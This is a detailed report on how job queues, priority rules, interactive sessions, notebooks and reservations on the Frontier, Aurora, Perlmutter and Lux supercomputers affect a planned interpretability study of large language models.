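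The activation collection in the study plan uses 100 nodes for five hours. That fits Frontier's six-hour band and Perlmutter's regular class, but Aurora again has no suitable queue. Like the sweep, the collection can run on 16 nodes for longer or on 256 for less time.

### Exceptions and overdrawn projects

Researchers can ask for exceptions. OLCF accepts requests for longer wall times or higher priority, and a council reviews them once a week. A weekly review is soon enough for a 36-hour training run planned a month ahead, but too slow for someone who wants to test a new idea the next day. NERSC suggests that researchers whose work fits none of its classes request a reservation, which sets nodes aside for them.

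Other limits apply once a project has used up its allocation. OLCF lets overdrawn projects keep running jobs at much lower priority, but limits those past 125% of their allocation to three running jobs at a time. On Aurora, the low-priority queues for overdrawn projects start at 256 nodes, which makes them awkward for small experiments. NERSC has a free class, called overrun, only for projects that have run out of time. Jobs in it have very low priority, and NERSC may stop them after two hours. NERSC also offers a version for half a node or less, so a small study could continue there if its runs are short and its results aren't urgent.

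### Lux and Discovery

Oak Ridge's new machine, Lux, would suit this work well. OLCF lists more than 500 nodes, each with eight 288 GB GPUs, or about 2,300 GB of GPU memory per node. One node could hold Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit form or Kimi K3.1 Pro in 4-bit form. On Frontier, the 4-bit Kimi model needs three nodes. Many experiments that need several nodes elsewhere would fit on one Lux node, which should remove some of the debugging.

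OLCF's user guide for Lux gives the current queue limits in a section called "Queues on Lux", and another section covers sharing nodes between jobs. If a study needs only one or two of a node's eight GPUs, the sharing rules may matter more than the maximum wall time.

Part of Lux runs under Slurm and part under Kubernetes, which manages programs that often run continuously as services. OLCF resizes the two parts to match demand. The Kubernetes part has its own "Run Policy", which OLCF added to the guide between mid-October and late November 2026, so the rules are probably not final yet.

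Getting time on Lux may be harder than fitting a job into its queues. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, the department's program to connect its computing and AI resources with its research facilities. The other half is for paying partners. OLCF lets them run jobs on any number of nodes, but they must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for every six months. The whole hypothetical study of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 640 node-hours on Frontier, and probably fewer on Lux. An interpretability group would therefore need a place in the Genesis Mission or a partner that had already bought time.

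Discovery, the leadership machine Oak Ridge is preparing, has no user guide yet. OLCF (2026) expects it to become available in 2028.

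## Estimating the wait: how job size affects priority

On Frontier and Aurora, a job's priority depends partly on its size, and the rules favor jobs hundreds of times larger than most interpretability experiments. Backfill can start a small job ahead of larger ones, so low priority does not always mean a long wait.

### The capability mandate

The Department of Energy requires Oak Ridge to devote a large part of Frontier to capability jobs. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability job as one that uses at least 20% of a leadership machine's available nodes, or about 1,900 nodes on Frontier. These jobs must account for at least 30% of the node-hours used in the year after a new machine opens, and at least 35% after that.

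The rule favors large jobs because they have almost nowhere else to run. A 4-node job could run on Perlmutter or on many university clusters, but very few machines have 6,000 nodes that can work on one problem. Large jobs would also struggle to start without priority, because if the scheduler gave each free node to the next small job, 6,000 nodes would never be free at the same time.

Capability jobs used 79% of Frontier's node-hours in 2023, when OLCF's minimum was 30%, and 58% in 2024, when it was 35%. The share left for smaller jobs doubled from 21% to 42%. In 2024 that share was about 30 million node-hours, and the hypothetical study of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 640 node-hours.

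With that much margin, OLCF could probably treat small jobs more generously and still meet its target. It is hard to know how much more, because the priority rules are part of the reason capability use is so high. Abraham and colleagues credit the high use partly to staff who help users scale up their code and partly to "aggressively" prioritizing capability jobs in the scheduler.

### Ranking jobs on Frontier

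OLCF adjusts a job's waiting time for its size through an aging boost, which treats large jobs as if they had been in the queue for several extra days:

| Nodes requested | Aging boost |
|---|---|
| 5,645–9,472 | 8 days |
| 1,882–5,644 | 4 days |
| 1–1,881 | none |

The two thresholds are about 20% and 60% of the machine, so the first boost starts almost exactly where a job begins to count toward the mandate.

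Suppose a researcher submits a 4-node job on 1 June and another group submits a 6,000-node job on 8 June. The small job has waited seven days by then, but the large job counts as eight days old when submitted, so it ranks ahead. Both jobs then age at the same rate, so their order doesn't change. If the group had submitted the large job on 10 June, the small job would have been nine days old and stayed ahead.

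After a small job has queued for eight days, a new job can no longer overtake it because of size alone. This limits how many jobs can overtake it, but not how long it waits, since the jobs already ahead of it may take days to run.

Below 1,882 nodes, job size does not affect priority. A 2-node patching job and a 1,500-node simulation submitted at the same moment have the same priority, but the scheduler can find room for the patching job much more easily. Adding nodes to a small experiment therefore does not raise its priority unless the job reaches 1,882 nodes, where the first boost begins.

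One job in the study plan, collecting activations, could be made large enough to gain priority. It takes about 490 node-hours and splits easily among copies of the model. On 1,882 nodes, 941 copies would finish in about 16 minutes, and the job would gain four days of priority. But each copy has to load first, which at the earlier estimate of 4 to 17 minutes would add between 125 and 530 node-hours and could double the charge. Loading would probably take even longer with all the copies reading from the file system at once. Using 100 nodes therefore seems the better choice unless the queue is very long, even though OLCF encourages users to run jobs as large as their code allows.

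Only four of a user's jobs can gain priority at a time, so a fifth job submitted with them may start gaining priority a day later. OLCF doesn't say how many days of priority the debug class adds, or whether a 2-node debug job would rank ahead of a 6,000-node production job.

### Starting a small job first

A 4-node job can start before a 6,000-node job that ranks ahead of it. If 5,500 of Frontier's nodes are idle and another 500 will come free in 90 minutes, the large job has to wait for those 500, and the 4-node job can run on idle nodes in the meantime.

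The researcher's job will take about 45 minutes, including loading the model. If the researcher requests one hour, the scheduler can start the job immediately, because the nodes will be free again before the large job needs them. If the researcher requests two hours, the maximum for a small job in Frontier's default class, the 4-node job would delay the 6,000-node job by half an hour, so it has to wait.

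The result depends on how many nodes the large job will leave unused. If 600 nodes were about to come free instead of 500, it would leave 100, and the two-hour request could also start at once. A researcher can't know that number in advance, so the shorter request is safer.

A request can also be too short, in which case the job is stopped at its time limit and the researcher loses any unsaved results and has to wait in the queue again. Researchers can reduce this risk by timing one full run, including loading, and adding a margin for a slow file system. If a queued job turns out to need less time, they can lower its limit without resubmitting it by running `scontrol update TimeLimit=1:00:00 JobID=12345`.

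Many users don't request time accurately. *An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices* (Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) plots requested against actual run times for jobs on Frontier from April 2023 to December 2024. Many jobs, particularly backfilled ones, finished early. Nodes therefore often come free sooner than scheduled, which opens gaps and lets some large jobs start earlier.

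Frontier's users took up 86.66% of its available node-hours in 2024, according to Abraham and colleagues. The other 11.2 million node-hours equal an average of nearly 1,300 idle nodes, some of which were probably being held for large jobs. The machine may have been completely full on some days, but the average suggests that a 2-node job with a short time request can often run on idle nodes. ALCF reported 94.7% utilization that year for Polaris, Argonne's smaller machine, which leaves less room for backfill.

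### Priority on Aurora

Argonne also gives larger jobs higher priority, but it lists its priority factors without weights, so researchers can't do the same calculation. They can tell that a 2,000-node job has an advantage over a 4-node one but can't express that advantage in days.

Shorter jobs gain priority faster on Argonne's machines, so an accurate time request moves a job up the queue and also makes it easier to backfill.

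The type of project also affects priority, but researchers usually can't control it. The leadership facilities divide time on their machines among INCITE, a second competitive program called the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and awards made at the facility director's discretion. Discretionary awards are the smallest share, about 10% at Oak Ridge, and are partly meant to bring in research fields that are new to these machines, so an interpretability group would probably start with one.

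Large jobs get a further advantage on Aurora's weekly Big Run Day. Users who submit capability jobs to the `prod` queue by 6 p.m. Central Time on Sunday can expect a priority boost at the start of the week, although ALCF sometimes skips it. A small job submitted on Sunday evening may therefore have more competition than one submitted on Wednesday. But the scheduler has to collect thousands of free nodes before a very large job can start, so Sunday night may be a good time for a half-hour job that can finish on those nodes first.

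ALCF does maintenance on some Mondays, which can delay long jobs well before the machine goes down. The scheduler can't start a job on nodes due for maintenance unless the job will finish before the maintenance begins. On a Thursday afternoon, a 36-hour autoencoder training run would fit before Monday morning, but a five-day run would have to wait until the following week. The command `pbs_rstat` lists upcoming maintenance.

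The 512-node cap on Aurora's capacity queue can also delay jobs. Once running jobs reach the cap, the next job has to wait even if thousands of other nodes are idle, and requesting less time won't help.

### Priority on Perlmutter

Perlmutter's 50% discount for GPU jobs on 128 nodes or more affects only the charge. NERSC lists no priority boost for size, so a 4-node job and a 400-node job in the regular class both enter the queue at "medium" priority.

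With the discount, an hour on 128 nodes is charged as 64 node-hours, while an hour on 127 is charged as 127. Any job that needs between 65 and 127 nodes would therefore be charged less if it requested 128, even if some of them sat idle. The charge is only part of the decision, though, because the scheduler needs longer to find 128 free nodes than 70.

Priority depends on the class instead:

| Priority | Perlmutter GPU classes |
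|---|---|
| Very high | realtime and another class with custom limits |
| High | premium, and the classes for interactive work |
| Medium | regular, shared, debug, preempt, debug_preempt |
| Very low | overrun and shared_overrun |

Premium jobs are charged at twice the regular rate, or four times the regular rate once a project has spent 20% of its allocation on premium jobs. A one-hour job on three nodes would be charged 6 or 12 node-hours instead of 3. That is reasonable for a single urgent experiment, but routine use would drain the allocation much faster.

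Debug jobs have only medium priority on Perlmutter, while on Frontier the debug class moves a job up the queue. A debug job on Perlmutter may still start sooner than a typical regular job, because tight limits on its size and length make it easy to backfill. A regular job of the same size and length should fit the same gaps.

### Projects that have used up their time

Frontier's penalties for exceeding an allocation are much larger than its boosts. OLCF takes 30 days off the apparent age of a job if its project has used between 100% and 125% of its time, and 365 days if the project has used more. Combining the penalties with the boosts gives each job a head start or a handicap:

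| Nodes requested | Project within its allocation | 100–125% used | Over 125% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,645–9,472 | +8 days | −22 days | −357 days |
| 1,882–5,644 | +4 days | −26 days | −361 days |
| 1–1,881 | 0 | −30 days | −365 days |

A 4-node job from a project with time left therefore ranks ahead of a 6,000-node job from an overdrawn one, even if the large job arrived three weeks earlier. A project with a 365-day penalty is unlikely to reach the front of the queue while others are using the machine. Its jobs will run mainly through backfill, which again favors small, short jobs.

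An interpretability project is unlikely to reach this point by accident. Discretionary awards on Frontier averaged about 28,800 node-hours in 2024 and started at 5,000, according to Abraham and colleagues. Even the smallest award would be seven times what the hypothetical study needs.

The penalties on other projects matter more because they lower the priority of competing jobs, but OLCF doesn't always apply them. In 2024, INCITE projects were using their time too slowly. To make sure the program received all its hours, OLCF stopped penalizing INCITE projects that had used between 100% and 125% of their allocation, starting in October. Jobs that would normally have ranked a month behind newly submitted ones then competed with them on equal terms. If OLCF does the same in other years, small jobs may wait longer in the last three months of the year.

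At Argonne, the penalty for using up an allocation depends on job size. An INCITE or ALCC project that has used up its allocation can keep running capability jobs through the normal queues during the first 11 months of its award, up to 125% of the allocation. Its smaller production jobs move to the low-priority backfill queues immediately. The project can still use queues other than `prod`, such as `debug`. That may include the capacity queue, but it isn't named in the policy, so the project would have to ask ALCF.

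### How long jobs actually wait

These rules determine the order of the queue, but the wait in hours also depends on how many jobs are ahead, how large they are and how soon running jobs finish. Neither OLCF nor ALCF appears to have published waits by job size for Frontier or Aurora.

The facilities' annual reviews don't supply the missing information about queue waits. Abraham and colleagues report how often Frontier was available, how much of it was in use and how much of that use came from capability jobs. These figures describe the machine more than the experience of using it. As of July 2026, the newest assessment and user survey on OLCF's *Center Reports* were the 2024 editions. The computing performance figures in ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* cover Polaris, not Aurora.

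In OLCF's 2024 user survey, 78% of Frontier's users were satisfied with its scheduling turnaround, the lowest rating for any aspect of the machine. The figure was 90% for Summit, the leadership machine that OLCF retired that November, and 95% for Andes, a smaller general-purpose cluster, where turnaround was the highest-rated aspect. Of the survey's 860 respondents, 639 had used Frontier. The survey didn't separate people who run small jobs from those who run large ones, so the 22% of Frontier users who weren't satisfied could include many with 6,000-node simulations.

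Borch and colleagues come closest to measuring waits on Frontier, but their paper contains few usable numbers. Even the size of their dataset is unclear. They report more than 1.5 million jobs and 18 million job steps (separate program runs within a job) in the abstract, but more than 0.5 million jobs and 7 million steps in the section describing the data. The larger totals may include tests and early runs from before April 2023, which they say they excluded from the analysis.

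Borch and colleagues plotted the wait for each job, excluding outliers, and colored the points by whether the job completed, failed or was canceled. The plot doesn't break the waits down by job size. They then gave images of such charts to Gemma 3, a Google language model, and prompted it to describe them. According to the model's output, March had more jobs than June with waits "exceeding 100,000 seconds", or almost 28 hours. Borch and colleagues present the language-model component as a proof of concept and do not claim scientific rigor for everything it produced. A model's estimate of the density of dots in an image is weak evidence for any particular number. Some jobs on Frontier plausibly wait more than a day, but the paper doesn't establish how many do, or whether they are large or small.

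### Calculating waits from Aurora's job records

Aurora's users can make better estimates of the wait because ALCF releases the underlying data. A file from ALCF (2026) contains Aurora's job records from 1 January to 16 July 2026, and another from ALCF (2026) covers Polaris for all of 2025. The Aurora file is about 165 MB uncompressed, small enough to analyze on a laptop.

ALCF's data dictionary lists a column for the number of nodes requested and two for the wait. One wait column covers all the time between submission and start, while the other excludes periods when the job was not eligible to run, for example because the user had put it on hold. In the dictionary's example, a job started 12 hours (43,200 seconds) after it entered the queue but was eligible for only 41,256 of those seconds. For the remaining time, about half an hour, it could not have started even on an empty machine.

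To estimate the wait for a 2-node job, a researcher could look at the eligible waits of jobs in the same queue with a similar size and requested wall time. The median is the typical wait, and about one job in ten waited longer than the 90th percentile. Other columns give the type of award and identify some of the jobs from overdrawn projects. Both affect priority, so it makes sense to compare only jobs from similar projects. The dictionary's examples come from Mira, a much older machine, and some columns may not apply to Aurora.

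Averages by job size can mislead if people submit small jobs in batches. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found that when a user submitted a burst of identical jobs on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer that also uses Slurm, jobs later in the burst tended to wait longer. For more than 40% of jobs, the correlation between a job's position in its burst and its wait was above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The delay appeared too quickly to come from Slurm's usual fair-share rule, which lowers the priority of heavy users over time. The paper suggests that a separate limit on bulk submissions caused it.

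Frontier's limit of four eligible jobs per user should have a similar effect. If small jobs arrive in bursts more often than large ones, their average wait will look long even when the first job in each burst starts quickly. In the Jean Zay analysis, the number of processor cores requested still affected the wait after allowing for bursts, but only in some partitions. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time should therefore compare its wait with the waits of other single jobs, or of the first job in each burst.

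### Forecasts for a particular job

Waits are easier to estimate on Perlmutter. NERSC's *Heatmap of Queue Wait Times and Number of Jobs* shows average waits in hours for a chosen queue class and range of dates, so a researcher can compare regular with debug or preempt over the past month before submitting a job. The number of jobs also matters, because an average based on three jobs is an unreliable guide to the next job's wait.

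On Frontier and Perlmutter, `squeue --start` shows Slurm's estimate of when a specific job will start. The estimate assumes that every job will use all the time it requested, but many jobs finish early. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) attributes schedulers' poor wait predictions to these inaccurate time requests and tests machine learning as an alternative. In simulations based on real job records, its models improved the predictions by a factor of 4.1. Researchers have tried similar methods on Polaris and on Theta, an earlier Argonne machine, using information such as the nodes, wall time and queue requested. Similar jobs can still have very different waits, which limits how accurate any such model can be.

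### Whether short AI jobs fit these rules

Borch and colleagues argue that conventional scheduling doesn't suit much of today's AI work. Training and running models often means launching many small, short jobs or keeping an interactive session open for a long time. They say scheduling policies mainly aim for high throughput and for fairness among long-running jobs. They acknowledge that some centers have added debug queues, job classes that the scheduler may interrupt, and fast access for live experiments, but consider these exceptions.

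The Frontier data can't show whether AI jobs waited longer than others, because the listed fields don't identify which jobs involved AI. The claim about AI workloads is based on earlier literature.

The part about short jobs also seems too broad. A single short job on a few nodes is the easiest kind to backfill, and a user with many independent short tasks can put them in one job. Frontier's users already do something like this, averaging about 14 steps per job by the smaller of the two totals.

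The argument is much stronger for runs that depend on each other, because each run has to be backfilled again, even if that happens quickly. Keeping a session open avoids this, but the job then needs its nodes for several hours and fits fewer gaps in the schedule.

Letting in more small jobs would also delay the large jobs that leadership machines exist to run. *More for Less* (2025) measured this effect by adding jobs to Theta's workload. With about 1,500 additional small jobs a day, waits rose by more than 10% for Theta's jobs of roughly 1,000 nodes or more and for those that ran longer than 8.3 hours. Some smaller jobs, such as those on 128 nodes, started sooner because they could use the gaps that opened while a delayed large job waited for its nodes.

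In *More for Less*, the length of the added jobs mattered more than their size. Jobs shorter than 30 minutes generally had little effect on anyone's wait, whether they used one node or 4,096. Frontier is a different machine with different users, so the percentages may not carry over. But if the pattern holds, a facility could admit many half-hour interpretability jobs without risking its capability target, while four-hour exploratory sessions would be harder to accommodate.

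### Using a wait estimate to plan a study

Once a project is running, its past jobs are probably the best guide to future waits. On the Slurm machines, `sacct` can list when each job was submitted, became eligible and started. Ten or twenty jobs of the same size and length are enough for a rough estimate, as long as the researcher repeats the estimate when the season or the queue policy changes.

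The median wait is a reasonable estimate for a single planned job, such as the 11-hour patching sweep. The average matters more for a series of jobs that each depend on the last, because their waits add up. A few very long waits can account for most of that average.

If 18 of the 20 debugging attempts in the study plan wait half an hour each and the other two wait 28 hours each, the median wait is half an hour. Multiplying that median by 20 gives an estimated total of 10 hours, but the actual total is 65 hours, 56 of which come from the two long waits.

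## Getting prompt access: interactive sessions, notebooks and reservations

In a live session, a researcher could make all 20 of those debugging attempts after waiting only once. At ten minutes each, they take three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 40 minutes of a four-hour session for reading error messages. Anyone with an allocation can request a live session on Frontier, Aurora or Perlmutter. To get nodes sooner or at a chosen time, a researcher has to accept a higher charge, submit a request form or have a link to a time-sensitive experiment.

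### Interactive jobs on Frontier and Aurora

On Frontier, `salloc` requests an interactive job. It takes the same options as a batch script, so `salloc -A ABC123 -p extended -N 2 -t 4:00:00` requests two nodes for four hours, enough for one of the exploratory sessions in the study plan. When the job starts, the researcher gets a command prompt on one of its nodes and sees output in the terminal. OLCF warns against adding a shell name to the end of the command, because that opens the session on a login node, where OLCF may kill a program as heavy as a language model.

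An interactive job still has to queue, because Slurm controls every compute node and users can't log in to one without a job. The job is subject to the limits and priority rules of its partition. A four-hour session on two nodes is too long for the batch partition, so it has to go to the extended partition, where it starts when it reaches the front of the queue or when a four-hour gap opens in the schedule.

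Start time matters more for an interactive session than for a script. If two nodes come free at 3 a.m., the session starts then, and its wall time runs out while the researcher sleeps. The wasted 8 node-hours are a small loss, but the researcher then has to queue again. Slurm can send an email when a job starts, and its `--begin` option keeps a job from starting before a given time, such as 9 a.m.

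The session also depends on the terminal that opened it, which `tmux` can keep running on the login node if the connection drops. Frontier assigns users at random to one of 17 login nodes, so the researcher has to note which one is running `tmux` to return to the session.

Debugging involves reloading the model many times, so it may help to copy the weights to the nodes' own drives first. On Frontier, this works only if the original request includes `-C nvme`. Copying each node's half of Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 3.4 minutes at the listed peak write speed of 2 GB per second. Each later load could then take closer to the 74 seconds needed to read that half back.

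On Aurora, the equivalent command is `qsub -I`. ALCF's example requests one node for an hour in the debug queue, and a prompt appears once a node is available. Two debug nodes can hold Llama 3.1 405B, but the one-hour limit is poorly suited to exploration. The 12 hours in the study plan would need 12 sessions, and reloading the model each time would take between 48 minutes and almost three and a half hours in total. The capacity queue allows up to a week on 16 nodes, and ALCF lists no rule against using it interactively.

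Interactive jobs can also help users recover from node failures, which ALCF calls "a fact of life" on Aurora. A special option lets a job continue after losing a node, so the user can remove that node from the list and restart the program on the others. ALCF generally recommends against the option because users have to find the faulty nodes themselves. For a model that fills two nodes, it would help only if the researcher had requested a third as a spare, which the debug queue doesn't allow.

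### Perlmutter's interactive classes

Perlmutter has queue classes for live sessions. According to NERSC, the interactive class offers up to four nodes for up to four hours, at high priority and the regular charge. A user may have two of these jobs at once. The shared_interactive class has the same time limit and priority but offers at most half a node. *Running Jobs on Perlmutter* (Lively and Gupta, 2024) lists half a node as two GPUs, 32 processor cores and about 120 GB of main memory.

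If no nodes are free, NERSC cancels an interactive request after six minutes. The researcher therefore soon knows whether they can start work, and the session won't start unexpectedly hours later. The `--immediate` option sets a longer wait in seconds, so `--immediate=1800` allows half an hour. Average wait times for interactive jobs probably understate how hard it is to get a session, because canceled requests never start and so aren't counted. The share of requests that succeed would be more informative.

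Interactive sessions can also be used for a wider range of work than the debug classes. NERSC allows development, testing, debugging, analysis and "other workflows in an interactive session", which clearly covers the search for the Eiffel Tower's layer. That search may not count as debugging on Frontier. In Perlmutter's debug class, NERSC can suspend the accounts of people who do production work.

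Memory is the main limitation. Four of the larger-memory nodes together have 1,280 GB of GPU memory, enough for Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit form with 470 GB to spare. Four standard nodes have 640 GB, so the model would have to run at 8 bits. *Perlmutter (NERSC)*, part of the documentation for RADICAL-Pilot, a tool that manages many tasks within a job, lists 256 larger-memory nodes out of 1,792 GPU nodes. Only one in seven can therefore serve the 16-bit request, which makes it more likely to fail at busy times.

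The constraint needs quotation marks on the command line, as in `-C "gpu&hbm80g"`. Without them, the shell ends the command at the ampersand and leaves out everything after it.

### Notebooks

A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines code with its results and opens in a web browser. A researcher runs one block of code, looks at the resulting number or plot, and writes the next block. The loaded model stays in memory between blocks, so each of the five patched runs of the layer search could be its own short block. The code runs on the compute node in a separate process called a kernel, as HPC.NRW's *HPC JupyterHub Leitfaden* explains. A service called JupyterHub starts notebooks for many users and requests the nodes for them.

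Perlmutter has the most generous notebook service of the three machines. Its jupyter class allows each user one session of up to four nodes for six hours, two hours longer than the interactive class. NERSC lets users choose a single GPU, a full node of four GPUs, or, through a menu, up to four nodes. Users can also open a notebook on a login node without charge. That is enough for plotting saved results or submitting batch jobs, but memory is limited to 30 GB per user.

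NERSC gives notebooks on compute nodes a large priority boost and lets them interrupt jobs in the preemptible classes, so a notebook can take over nodes from discounted preempt jobs within minutes. Few of these nodes may be available when few people submit such jobs, and NERSC cancels a notebook request that hasn't received nodes after ten minutes. NERSC tracks how often this happens and adjusts the discounts or queue rules in response. It also monitors the jupyter class for other uses, so a researcher can't use its six hours for an ordinary terminal session.

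Frontier's service is much more limited. OLCF's *Jupyter on Frontier* described it in April 2026 as experimental and available only from Oak Ridge's own network, so most university researchers cannot use it unless they can connect through the laboratory. Each session gets one node for one hour, whatever the user enters in the request form. The node comes from a pool of 64 shared with small debugging jobs and other on-demand services.

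Users who need more can start a notebook through Frontier's debug or normal class, but the request expires if the notebook hasn't started within five minutes. To release the node, users have to stop the notebook server from its control panel, because closing the browser tab doesn't release it.

OLCF also runs an older notebook service outside Frontier. Each session can use one NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, and 32 GB of system memory. The pool of GPUs is small and sometimes fully in use, and a session ends after an hour of inactivity. The V100 came with either 16 GB or 32 GB of GPU memory. A 1.5-billion-parameter model would fit on either version, but an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form would need the larger one. The service is more useful for examining results, because it can read the same file systems as Frontier. A researcher could collect activations in a Frontier batch job and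 explore them in a notebook without holding a Frontier node.

In July 2026, Argonne had a JupyterHub for Polaris and another machine, Sophia, but not for Aurora, according to ALCF's *Running JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook on Aurora*. Aurora users have to start an interactive job themselves, launch the notebook server on its compute node and open an encrypted connection from their own computer through a login node. The notebook can run for as long as the job does, which in the capacity queue could be days. Users can also attach the notebook to a batch job that is already running, so they don't have to be at a terminal when the job starts.

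### Driving a split model from a notebook

A notebook's kernel is a single process on a single node, but it can use every GPU in that node, and common libraries will split a model's layers across them. A researcher could therefore explore a 70-billion-parameter model from a notebook on one Frontier node in much the same way as a small model on one GPU.

However, the process can't directly use GPUs in another node. A model on two Frontier nodes usually runs as 16 processes, one for each GPU, each holding a sixteenth of the weights. The command `srun` starts such processes on Frontier and Perlmutter, and `mpiexec` starts them on Aurora. All 16 have to run the same step at the same time because each needs partial results from the others.

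If the kernel is one of the 16 processes and the researcher runs code that patches layer 16, the kernel computes its share and then waits for the other 15, which never received the instruction. The notebook hangs without an error message.

To avoid this, the researcher starts 16 worker processes that stay running and uses a controller to connect them to the notebook. Ray and ipyparallel are two tools that can do this. Each experiment then goes through four steps:

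1. The notebook sends the prompt and the intervention to every worker.
2. The workers run the model together and exchange partial results over the network.
3. At layer 16, the workers that hold the relevant activations replace them.
4. One worker returns the result, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

The notebook receives only a few numbers, so moving the results takes almost no time. Errors are harder to handle, because if one worker crashes mid-run, the other 15 may wait for it indefinitely, and the researcher may have to restart all 16 and reload the model.

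A command prompt has the same limitation. Running a script through `srun` starts all 16 processes correctly, but they exit when the script ends, so the next run has to load the model again. At four minutes per load, 100 separate runs would take more than six and a half hours of loading alone, which is longer than the session. An interactive job on several nodes therefore avoids repeated queue waits, but every run still reloads the model unless the researcher sets up workers that stay running.

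This is a good reason to fit a model on one node where possible. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 405B fits on one Frontier node with about 107 GB of memory free, and a researcher can run it from an ordinary notebook. The researcher can explore with that version, then check the few interesting results on the 16-bit model in a batch job.

### Models that fit each kind of session

The table uses limits from April to August 2026 and counts only GPU memory:

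| Session | GPU memory | Longest session | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter notebook, 1 GPU | 40 GB | 6 h | 8 billion parameters, 16-bit |
| Perlmutter shared_interactive, 2 GPUs | 80 GB | 4 h | 8 billion, 16-bit |
| Perlmutter notebook, 1 node | 160 GB | 6 h | 70 billion, 16-bit |
| Frontier notebook, 1 node | 512 GB | 1 h | Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit |
| Perlmutter interactive, 4 larger nodes | 1,280 GB | 4 h | Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit |
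| Aurora debug, 2 nodes | 1,536 GB | 1 h | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4-bit |
| Aurora capacity, 16 nodes | 12,288 GB | 7 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16-bit |
| Frontier extended, 64 nodes | 32,768 GB | 24 h | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16-bit |

Two of these fits are tight. The 70-billion-parameter model leaves 20 GB free on a standard Perlmutter node, which is enough for patching short prompts but perhaps not for computing gradients. Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves 46 GB in total across the 12 GPUs of Aurora's two debug nodes, or less than 4 GB per GPU. Loading the model could also take much of the hour.

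One GPU in a Perlmutter notebook is enough for the small models used in most of the papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed, so the queue hardly matters for them. Prompt access is harder to get for models that need five or more Perlmutter nodes. At 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the memory available in Perlmutter's interactive class by 210 GB. On Frontier and Aurora, interactive sessions have to go through the ordinary queue.

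### Premium jobs and priority boosts

Jobs can use Perlmutter's premium class with the permission of the project's lead researcher and don't need committee approval. NERSC intends the class for unexpected scientific emergencies and tries to keep it to at most 10% of all use. It has the same "high" priority as the interactive class but at least twice the charge, so it makes sense only for jobs that are too large or too long for an interactive session. For example, NERSC would charge at least 40 node-hours to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on five larger nodes for four hours.

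OLCF and ALCF have no such class, but users can ask staff to move their jobs up the queue. OLCF recommends a priority boost for anyone who needs quick turnaround "for a few jobs or for a period of time". ALCF calls it a score boost, and its *Machine Reservations and Score Boosts* recommends one for work that fits the normal queue limits, because the scheduler can still fill the machine efficiently around it. Users have to explain why they need the boost, and ALCF doesn't approve every request.

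A boost could greatly shorten the wait for an exploratory session. A four-hour, two-node job is too long for many backfill gaps, but if it ranked first in the queue it would need only two nodes to come free, and jobs end all the time on a machine of nearly 10,000 nodes. The boost still doesn't guarantee a start time, but a researcher who wants sessions throughout a month can probably accept that, since an hour's delay to one session does little harm.

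### Reservations

OLCF recommends reserving nodes only when they must be available at a particular time, such as for a live demonstration at a conference.

A reservation is charged for its whole period, whether or not anyone uses the nodes. In OLCF's example, reserving 2,000 nodes for eight hours uses 16,000 node-hours. Interpretability work needs much less. Reserving two nodes for the study's three exploratory sessions would use 24 node-hours, which is what the study plan already allows if the researcher uses every session in full.

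The rule against idle nodes is a bigger concern. OLCF cancels a reservation if activity stays below 50% of the reserved resources for more than 30 minutes. It doesn't define activity. A program that keeps a model loaded occupies both nodes the whole time, but in the exploratory sessions it computes for only about eight minutes in four hours. If OLCF counts nodes with running jobs, the session is safe. If it counts busy GPUs, the reservation could end within the first hour. A researcher would have to ask OLCF which it counts before relying on a reservation.

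Argonne has a similar rule without a threshold. ALCF may cancel an underused reservation without notice, and gives the example of a user who reserves 12 hours for interactive work and then goes to lunch, leaving the nodes idle. The example suggests that interactive work can justify a reservation, as long as someone is using the nodes.

To get a reservation, a project needs time left in its allocation and a reason the normal queues won't meet its needs. ALCF asks for at least five business days' notice. Approval is hardest around the annual Supercomputing conference and at the end of the yearly award cycles, when many projects are trying to use their remaining hours. When the reservation ends, ALCF stops all its jobs with no grace period, so results have to be on disk before then.

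According to NERSC's *Reservations*, users must request a reservation a week ahead. NERSC charges for idle time but stops charging when a user ends a reservation early, so a two-node, five-hour reservation that ends after three hours costs 6 node-hours instead of 10. Users can ask NERSC to end a reservation automatically 15 minutes after the last job finishes. This could end the reservation while a researcher is thinking between jobs, and NERSC can't schedule a replacement until the next business day. Keeping one job running throughout prevents this.

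Neither NERSC's usual wall-time limits nor the interactive class's four-node limit applies inside a reservation, so a reservation is the clearest way to get a live session with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Perlmutter. NERSC says reservations are typically for "interactive debugging at scale" or for processing data during an experiment, not for speeding up production runs. Debugging an intervention that fails on a model split across five nodes plausibly fits that description, but running a patching sweep does not.

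The notice periods make reservations less useful for exploratory work. A researcher can book Tuesday afternoon for whatever questions are open by then, but must wait for the next booking or go through the queue to test an idea that comes up on Wednesday.

### Realtime access and the American Science Cloud

Two Perlmutter classes, realtime and express_amsc, rank above premium and interactive, yet NERSC charges them at the regular rate.

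Users must apply for the realtime class, which is for jobs connected to something outside the computer that needs processing on demand. An older NERSC policy, *Queues and Charges*, gives the example of someone using a large telescope. An astronomer has the telescope for certain nights and may need to analyze one image before deciding where to point it next. If the analysis finishes the next afternoon, the observing time is over and the object may have faded.

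The Department of Energy is extending this kind of access through its Integrated Research Infrastructure, a program to connect experiments directly to its computing facilities. According to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), the program's programming interface lets software submit jobs remotely to NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne. A script could use it to send an experiment to whichever of the three has room, provided the project has time at all of them. Each facility's scheduler still decides when the job starts, so remote submission does not bypass the queue.

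The interface is also part of the American Science Cloud (AmSC), a platform that links AI models, data and computing across the department's laboratories. The name express_amsc suggests NERSC created the class for AmSC's jobs, but NERSC doesn't specify in its list of classes who may use it.

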